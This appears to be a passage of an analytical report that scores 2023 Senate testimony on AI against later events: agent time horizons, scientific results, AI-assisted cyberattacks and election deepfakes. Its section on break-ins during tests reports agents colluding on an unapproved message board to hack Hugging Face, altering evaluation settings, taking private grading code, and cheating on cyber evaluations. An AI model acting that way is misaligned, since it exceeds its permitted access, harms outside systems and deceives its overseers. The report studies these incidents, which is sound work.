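The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, such as researching a market and writing a report on it. The program prompted GPT-4 to break the goal into steps and pick the first one, which might be searching the web, saving a file or running some code. It carried out that step, gave GPT-4 the result and prompted it for the next step. It repeated this loop until GPT-4 marked the goal as complete or the user stopped the program.

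In May 2023 Marcus told senators that AutoGPT had direct access to the internet, could write source code and had "increased powers of automation". He said this "may well have drastic and difficult to predict security consequences". Both Hendrix's rush transcript and the text of the statement that TIME published contain those words.

Blumenthal raised AutoGPT with Amodei ten weeks later. According to Hendrix's July transcript, Amodei described it as "commandeering" chatbots that nobody had designed as agents. He said such systems were "not particularly effective at that yet" and saw no great danger in them so far, but he thought they might be "a taste of the future" and connected them with the long-term risks he described.

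Amodei was right about the AutoGPT of 2023. Users found that it repeated searches, got stuck in loops and lost track of the goal. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in only about 6,000 words at once, and the record of a long job soon exceeded that limit. Mistakes also accumulated, as they did in Mythos Preview's virus plans. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs an error completes a fifty-step job only about 8% of the time. People manage long jobs by noticing and correcting their mistakes, but GPT-4 often carried on from its own.

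### How long a task agents can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, METR's measure of progress in AI agents. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. Agents are generally less likely to succeed at tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length, measured by how long it takes people, at which an agent would succeed half the time.

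The horizon describes how hard a task is and does not directly measure how long an agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks they can complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
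| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 16 hours or more, beyond the reliable range |

The increase from 5 minutes to 12 hours is 144-fold, or about seven doublings in 35 months. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so the early and late rows are not strictly comparable. With the larger set, METR lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from about 165 days to 131. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, the areas where AutoGPT had been weakest.

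The latest figures are much less certain than the early ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought that much too conservative. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

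Outside statisticians have tested the method too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were of nearly equal difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid rise after GPT-4 was within this easier range, but the later rise to 12 hours was not.

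### Where agents still fall short

A success rate of 50% is a low standard for work that nobody checks. In February 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 and a half hours for 50% success, which it later corrected to about 12, and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80% success. In the original estimates, the 80% horizon was about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon. If the failures were random slips spread evenly over a task, it would be about a third, since 0.5 to the power 0.32 is about 0.8.

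The likely reason is that a model fails some tasks however often it tries. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running such an agent five times will not help with a task it always fails, and a user may not know in advance which tasks those are.

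METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and a result a program can score. The people whose completion times set the scale had no more background than a new employee would. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

By November 2026 METR had added longer and more open-ended work to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used this work to assess how far AI could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse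 than people did. However, METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it for those of a year earlier.

Results from inside the companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared company data with estimates that commentators had extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, and the extrapolations are not METR's own measurements. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to treat a horizon in hours as the length of shift an agent could work in an office. Kelly Hong's test for Epoch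 AI, in which no model met the standard for an employee, supports the same caution.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored, more than to steal the answers.

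OpenAI described a related episode on 19 July, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the description in *AI #195* (November 2026). Five agents built on what other agents had done to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which a Claude model taking a security test broke into a real outside system. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to conceal anything.

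Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence of autonomy than OpenAI's because the models were doing roughly what their testers had asked, though in a place where they should not have been doing it. They still had to work through many steps without help, which AutoGPT could rarely do. In OpenAI's case, the agents also found a way to cooperate and pursued something outside the assignment. That is closer to what Amodei meant by long-term risks, which his written statement linked to systems with more autonomy and more "ability to directly manipulate the external world".

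All these agents were working for companies that had set out to test their hacking skills. The companies supplied the computers and could switch the agents off. The incidents show that agents could do real damage without anyone directing each step, but not that they could keep themselves running or pursue plans of their own for months.

### Verdicts on the two warnings about agents

Marcus's warning cannot be scored, because it has no deadline, "may well" gives no probability, and "drastic" could mean one stolen password or the failure of a power grid. It is also unclear whether "this" referred to AutoGPT or to any AI with internet access and the ability to write code. The warning looks exaggerated if he meant only AutoGPT, which was too unreliable to do much. If he meant the broader group, the break-ins of 2026 are a good example of what he described. They were also hard to predict, as he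 had said, since the companies running the tests had not expected them. Marcus gets no formal credit for the warning, but a senator who remembered it in July 2026 would have had reason to think well of him.

Amodei twice said that truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away, which implies that they would not arrive before 25 July 2026. Only this earliest date can be checked, because he never gave a latest one.

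That part of the forecast was correct if "truly autonomous" means able to carry on complex work indefinitely without people. METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, two months after the deadline, and judged it a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. If it couldn't, the weaker models publicly available in July almost certainly couldn't either. Anthropic had a chance to edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

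Someone who takes "truly autonomous" to mean acting without permission could reasonably mark the same remark as failed, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so without permission. Amodei's examples of long-term risk, such as AI copying itself without human control, favour the more demanding meaning. His phrase "a taste of the future" was vague but broadly right. AutoGPT was a poor product, but later agents use the same basic method of putting a model in a loop with tools.

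### The forecast of "extraordinary insights"

The second forecast appears in Amodei's written statement, just before the passage on biology. He wrote that in two to three years AI systems "may facilitate extraordinary insights" across "broad swaths of many science and engineering disciplines". In the next sentence he wrote more firmly, without giving a separate date, that this "will cause a revolution in technology and scientific discovery". Earlier in the statement, he wrote more modestly that systems "may become much better at science and engineering".

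The word "facilitate" sets a low bar for AI's role, since using a model for one important step would count, but the rest of the forecast's wording is demanding. A fair criterion is that by 25 July 2026 AI had contributed to major results, as judged by specialists, in several largely unrelated disciplines. This criterion leaves out the predicted revolution, which cannot be scored.

### Results before the deadline

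Biology provides some of the better evidence for forecasts that AI would contribute to scientific work. In May 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, by Abramson and colleagues, described a system that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Researchers had used its predecessor widely, and two of that system's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in October 2024. The prize fell inside the period, but it should not count as a fulfilled forecast because the work it rewarded was older than the testimony.

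*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial of a lung disease drug that AI had helped to design, including the choice of its target. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost some. The trial had only 71 patients, and a larger one could still overturn the result.

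The claims in materials science were bigger and drew more criticism. Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023). The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little in it that was new, credible and useful at once.

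Hurricane forecasters had a more practical gain. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). A model that predicts a storm's path better may save lives, but meteorologists don't necessarily learn anything new from it about why storms move as they do.

Mathematics moved from small improvements to complete solutions:

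- In December 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, reported a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496.
- In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues, in *AlphaEvolve*, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needed.
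- In January 2026, Sothanaphan, in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, wrote up a proof by two AI systems of a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős. He called it the first problem on a well-known list of Erdős's questions that people regarded as fully solved by AI on its own.

These results span enough subjects that "many disciplines" is reasonable, but "extraordinary" is harder to defend. AlphaFold 3 probably comes closest, while most of the others were useful advances of a kind that specialists make every year. Several also came from systems built for a single purpose. These count because Amodei referred to "AI systems" in general, but they provide little evidence about his extrapolation, which concerned the growing power of models like Claude.

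Evidence from within the period also suggested that agents were not yet good independent researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the people who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

### The results that came later

Much more striking results followed within four months. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had used to argue that certain problems are hard. Under the hypothesis, solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the refutation had a machine-checked proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within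 days. Anthropic's model had found the core of a separate refutation on 16 October without human input, according to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, which he had found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

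The refutation came 93 days after Amodei's deadline and the proof 118 days after, so neither counts. A possible exception is if a model already finished in July made one of these discoveries in October, because the ability would then have existed before the deadline. The companies have the records that could settle this. A miss of three or four months is small when judging Amodei's method rather than his date. Anyone who had planned in 2023 for AI to take decades to reach such results would have been much further off.

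### Whether mathematics is enough

Even without the deadline, these proofs would not satisfy the forecast by themselves. Mathematics and theoretical computer science are closely related, and unlike most sciences, both produce proofs that a computer can check. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training has driven the gains in mathematics and coding, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A biologist may wait months for an experiment, and a drug trial takes years. Rapid progress in proofs is therefore weak evidence of similar progress in laboratory science.

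The best candidate from biology shows the difficulty. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude.

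Some mathematicians would also question the word "insights". The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, though a version of 76,000 lines followed five days later. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that the purpose of solving them is understanding. A proof that people cannot follow settles whether a statement is true, but may do little to help them understand why.

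The forecast partly held. By July 2026 AI had contributed to advances in biology, medicine, weather forecasting and mathematics, but few were extraordinary, and the evidence outside mathematics was uneven. A scorer who required major insights in each of many disciplines would mark the forecast as failed. One who accepted AlphaFold 3 and a handful of smaller results might say it held, but Amodei would deserve only modest credit because "may facilitate" is such a weak claim.

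## Cyberattacks

Right after the forecast of scientific progress, Amodei wrote that the same advances would "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc". He was concerned that people could misuse AI "on a grand scale" in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and especially biology. The passage covers the same two to three years, so its deadline was also 25 July 2026.

Later in the statement, Amodei sounded less sure, writing "we suspect that similar misuse may be possible" in the cyber, chemical and nuclear fields. He described no study of cyberattacks to support this extrapolation.

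### What kind of attack

The word "cyberattack" covers a more convincing fraudulent email, a beginner breaking into a company with a program's help, the discovery of a previously unknown flaw, and an AI system running an entire operation alone. These vary widely in difficulty, and the witnesses were not always clear about which they meant.

| Witness | Date | Forecast | Kind of attack | Deadline |
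|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | March 2023 | Abilities then limited to states could reach "a much larger number of actors" | State-level attacks by other groups | None |
| Marcus | May 2023 | "Drastic and difficult to predict security consequences" | Agents that write code and use the internet | None |
| Amodei | July 2023 | Misuse "on a grand scale" | Not stated, but by more people | 25 July 2026 |
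| Saunders, in writing | September 2024 | AGI could bring "systems autonomously conducting cyberattacks" | Autonomous operations | None |
| Saunders, in answer to Blumenthal | September 2024 | At least a 10% chance of AI capable of catastrophe | "Unprecedented" cyberattacks, as one example | 17 September 2027 |

Saunders described the kind of attack most clearly, but his written warning was about what AGI might do. He did not say that autonomous attacks could not happen before AGI.

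None of these forecasts compares attackers' gains with defenders'. Amodei came closest when he explained why Anthropic built such systems. He wrote that the best mitigations for the risks of powerful AI "often also involve powerful AI", which implies that defenders would benefit too. He did not predict which side would benefit more, so nobody can score the remark.

### An official forecast for comparison

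Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made a much more precise forecast in January 2024. Its report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covers two years and uses probability terms from an official scale. Its main judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. On that scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%, so the forecast would get a Brier score of 0.0025 or better if it came true and 0.90 or worse if it did not.

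The NCSC also expected the largest improvement in social engineering, which means tricking people into giving something away, among attackers with little skill. It expected those attackers to get no better at moving through a network once inside, and the most capable states to improve only minimally. It considered more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025. It expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the threat, but said it needed more work to judge how much.

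Even this forecast is hard to score. The NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively, but attacks can increase for other reasons. In its annual review for the same year, the NCSC (2024) stated that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. The agency's own account therefore supports its main judgement, but doesn't show how many attacks there would have been without AI.

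### AI in real attacks

The first company reports were fairly reassuring. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had used OpenAI's models for research, translation and simple coding. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 offered only limited help beyond what tools without AI could provide. In January 2025, Google likewise found that attackers using its Gemini models were becoming more productive but had not developed new abilities.

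Anthropic reported more serious cases later that year. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in that campaign, with people stepping in only for a handful of important decisions.

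Some security researchers doubted the November report. Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Other critics pointed out that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would help defenders look for the same intruders. Anthropic said that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The 80% to 90% figure measures the amount of work, not its importance, and the decisions that people kept may have mattered most.

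Still, if the report is broadly right, the NCSC underestimated how much AI would help with one stage of an attack. It had expected AI to give minimal help with moving through networks before January 2026, but the report describes a state-backed group that relied on a commercial AI model to do this.

The cases of 2026 involved Artex, an open-source program that anyone could obtain. Released in July, it uses commercial AI models to automate parts of an attack. The European Commission detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October, and the EU's computer security team reportedly traced it to Artex, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and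 knew of no ransom demand. The EU had never before reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool, according to *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

The FBI warned in November that criminals and states were using Artex against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors worldwide. Some intruders had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

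On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). It added that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. AI tools made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also easy to detect.

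Specialists differed on how AI affects the skill an attacker needs. The NCSC said the tools that these AI agents use offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne said that programs like Artex let attackers succeed "with less skill than ever before". Both can be right, because a program may add little to what a skilled attacker can do but let a less skilled one do the same. Only Williams's point supports Amodei's forecast of a wider set of attackers.

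### What the reports can miss

An AI company can see what its own customers type, but often can't see what happens to the victim. It sees nothing when an attacker runs an open model on a private computer. An intrusion may also leave the victim no sign of whether a person or a program planned it. Many victims say nothing in public. The Commission confirmed the attack on its systems four weeks after detecting it, and only after POLITICO had reported it. Its spokesperson said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective, which is a reasonable motive but leaves outsiders with an incomplete count of attacks.

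The count can also rise without any change in what attackers do. Once investigators know what traces Artex leaves, they will recognise it in cases they would earlier have attributed to ordinary hackers. The present tools are easy to detect, so if attackers switch to one that is harder to detect, the count could fall even as the problem gets worse.

The British statements from the autumn of 2026 show how uncertain the timing is. On 22 September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By 3 November, experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC dated its "marked rise" to September. Reports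 of attacks may have taken weeks to arrive. AI-assisted attacks may also have been replacing older kinds, so they could have increased without much change in the total.

The record number of fixes is the best evidence that AI helps defenders. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. But his colleague Dave Chismon expected attackers to gain more, at least in the short term, because defenders could not yet rely on AI systems that act on their own. Fixes also protect an organisation only after it installs them.

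### The British test networks

Tests measure a model's ability more directly than incident reports do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company and would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI noted that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, so someone checking Amodei's forecast in the spring of 2024 would have found little sign of it coming true.

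The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. The model began with access to the network, which had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the same test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Decoder also reported that a later version of Mythos Preview then finished it in six of ten attempts. If the earlier and later versions were equally good, the later one would still do at least that much better by chance about 18% of the time. Better evidence of improvement is that the later version also completed AISI's other range, a simulation of industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete.

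AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It had stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both of OpenAI's newest large models had taken over the network in every completed run. The table uses figures from AISI and from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

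| Model | Network | Complete successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

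Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, but even that rate would be a large improvement on April's results. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The tests had important limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. In July AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations (listed among its publications), so a high score can partly reflect shortcuts. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6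 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" class.

These results bear on OpenAI's "Critical" rating for dangerous cyber abilities. According to OpenAI, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. In August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. AISI later judged that its results supported the rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is closer to the second criterion, while Irregular's failures on the hardest real systems are a reason for caution about the first.

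The speed surprised specialists too. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This raises the implied yearly growth from a little under threefold to almost sixfold. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

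### Verdicts on ability, use and damage

Amodei's forecast was correct about ability. By July 2026, models without safeguards could take over a weakly defended network from the inside, and many such networks exist. Running more copies of a model is also far easier than training more hackers. If "a grand scale" must include well-defended companies, one could reasonably say the forecast missed its deadline, because the evidence that models could attack those companies came in December. OpenAI still called Astra an "upcoming model" in August, and only the company knows whether it had finished the model by 25 July. Amodei gets limited credit in any case, because "could be misused" is a weak claim.

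The forecast partly held if scored on whether attackers were using AI this way. Criminals and at least one state-backed group had done so before the deadline, but few cases were well documented. The "marked rise" the NCSC described began more than five weeks after the deadline.

Amodei never predicted a particular amount of damage, so that part cannot be scored. If he meant that AI would cause large-scale damage by July 2026, he was wrong on the public evidence. Extorting 17 organisations is a serious crime, but ordinary criminal groups had done as much without AI. British officials still expected the worst effects to come later. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned in November of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency also thought attackers were likely to use AI to exploit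 known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028.

Matheny's warning cannot be scored because it had no deadline. The attacks of autumn 2026 support it only weakly, because they spread ordinary criminal techniques more widely, whereas Matheny was worried about abilities that only states had.

Saunders's forecasts are still open. His written warning looks sound even though its condition, AGI, has not been met, because AI can already conduct attacks autonomously, at least in simulations. Scoring the forecast he gave Blumenthal would first require deciding what makes an attack "unprecedented".

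Much may depend on when attackers can get such a model without safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that, on cyber tasks, the best open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps. If the gap stayed the same, anyone could first download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra sometime between about March and June 2027.

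## Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Forecasts about elections had an obvious deadline because senators kept asking about the US presidential election of 5 November 2024. Most of the concern was about deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, videos or recordings in which a real person seems to do or say something they never did. Blumenthal's cloned voice at the May 2023 hearing was an example. Some witnesses also worried about chatbots that could argue with voters one at a time, and the evidence on those is quite different.

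### What the witnesses predicted

In May 2023 Hawley asked Altman about models that could predict voters' opinions and help campaigns steer them. Altman called this one of his "areas of greatest concern", according to Hendrix. He meant a broader ability to persuade people through "one-on-one" interactive disinformation, and noted that an election was due the next year. He expected people to adapt, as they had to Photoshop, but said this would be "like that, but on steroids".

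Marcus was firmer. He said of the new systems that "outsiders will use them to affect our elections" and that "democracy itself is threatened".

In July Russell described giving a system everything a person had published and asking it for a disinformation campaign aimed at that person. "And then we can do that for a million people before lunch," he said, according to Hendrix's transcript. He added that such personalized campaigns have "a far greater effect" than broadcasting the same falsehood to everyone. Bengio warned that people could cheaply adapt an openly released model to act as a troll.

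Witnesses at the Senate Rules Committee's September 2023 hearing disagreed about the threat AI posed to elections. Potter feared that unchecked deception could make it "virtually impossible" to know who was speaking in a political message. Simon called AI an amplifier of existing threats and was cautiously optimistic that voters would adapt. Chilson said that people who spread misinformation already had cheap ways to make it, and that their real difficulty was distributing it. Cohn saw "no indication" that deepfakes posed a serious risk of changing how people voted. Schumer, who spoke as a senator and not a witness, said that "no election will be unaffected".

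These statements mix three claims: that fakes would appear, that they would be widespread, and that they would change votes or results. Each needs its own evidence. Marcus's phrase "affect our elections" could mean any of the three.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the man responsible $6 million. Scanlan, the state's top election official, testified at the Senate's deepfake hearing in April 2024.

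The call confirmed the claim that fakes would appear, but it is weaker evidence that AI made a difference. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that everyone heard the same recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. It also could only have worked on people who believed the president was phoning to ask them to stay home. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, but his win does not show how many people the call kept from voting.

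### How many fakes there were

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's list of AI uses in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, which included parodies and campaign material such as a candidate's speech translated into another language. They estimated that the content in each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or an actor.

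The two had predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were partly judging their own forecast. But they did not choose the cases, and other evidence supports them. They cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or misleading captions, were seven times as common as AI fakes in the American campaign.

IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) counted 215 incidents of generative AI use across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. At least one incident occurred in 80% of those countries. Foreign actors produced 20% of the incidents, and candidates or parties produced 25%. Because another 46% had no known source, the true foreign share could be anywhere from 20% to 66%.

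Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed American count in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*. They collected 231 deepfakes posted between May and December 2024, including 169 images. Donald Trump appeared in 111 and Kamala Harris in 79. About two-thirds date from six days in mid-August, shortly before the Democratic convention.

All of these counts are incomplete. Postiglione and colleagues drew on an existing database, fact-checkers and news alerts, so they could find only fakes that someone had noticed. They dropped 59 items that were no longer online and counted a fake once even if it had appeared on several platforms. Their collection probably misses fakes sent through private messages.

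Findings also depend on whether a study counts any use of AI or only interference. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *GenAI at the Ballot Box* reports that experts found some use of generative AI in nearly every national election since mid-2023. In May 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. A campaign that openly uses AI to illustrate a leaflet would count towards the foundation's finding but not the institute's.

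Deepfakes were a small part of the false material that people saw. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports that Meta put AI content at less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers reviewed on its platforms in 2024. Meta also found that AI had made covert influence campaigns only slightly more productive. Meta was judging its own platforms, but its figure is consistent with the independent counts.

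### Whether fakes changed votes

The Turing Institute studied several of the year's elections and reported to a House of Commons committee in January 2025. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell reported "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. He said this was because there was little such material compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed it often already agreed with it.

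The institute found more viral AI disinformation in the American campaign than in earlier elections that year, though the amount was still moderate. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarises the institute's analysis of three prominent fakes. The ten most influential accounts that shared a fake Harris video all belonged to well-known right-leaning people, and none looked like a bot. A fake video of a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Trump spread partly through the press, as four of its ten main amplifiers were news providers or fact-checkers who had reported that it was fake.

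Cases abroad are just as hard to judge. Two days before Slovakia's election of September 2023, a fake recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second, but nobody has separated the recording's effect from that of other events in those days. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, mainly over concerns about a coordinated social media campaign and undeclared funding, not deepfakes. In Indonesia, Kapoor and Narayanan thought AI's main role was to soften the image of the winning candidate, a former general, through friendly cartoon avatars.

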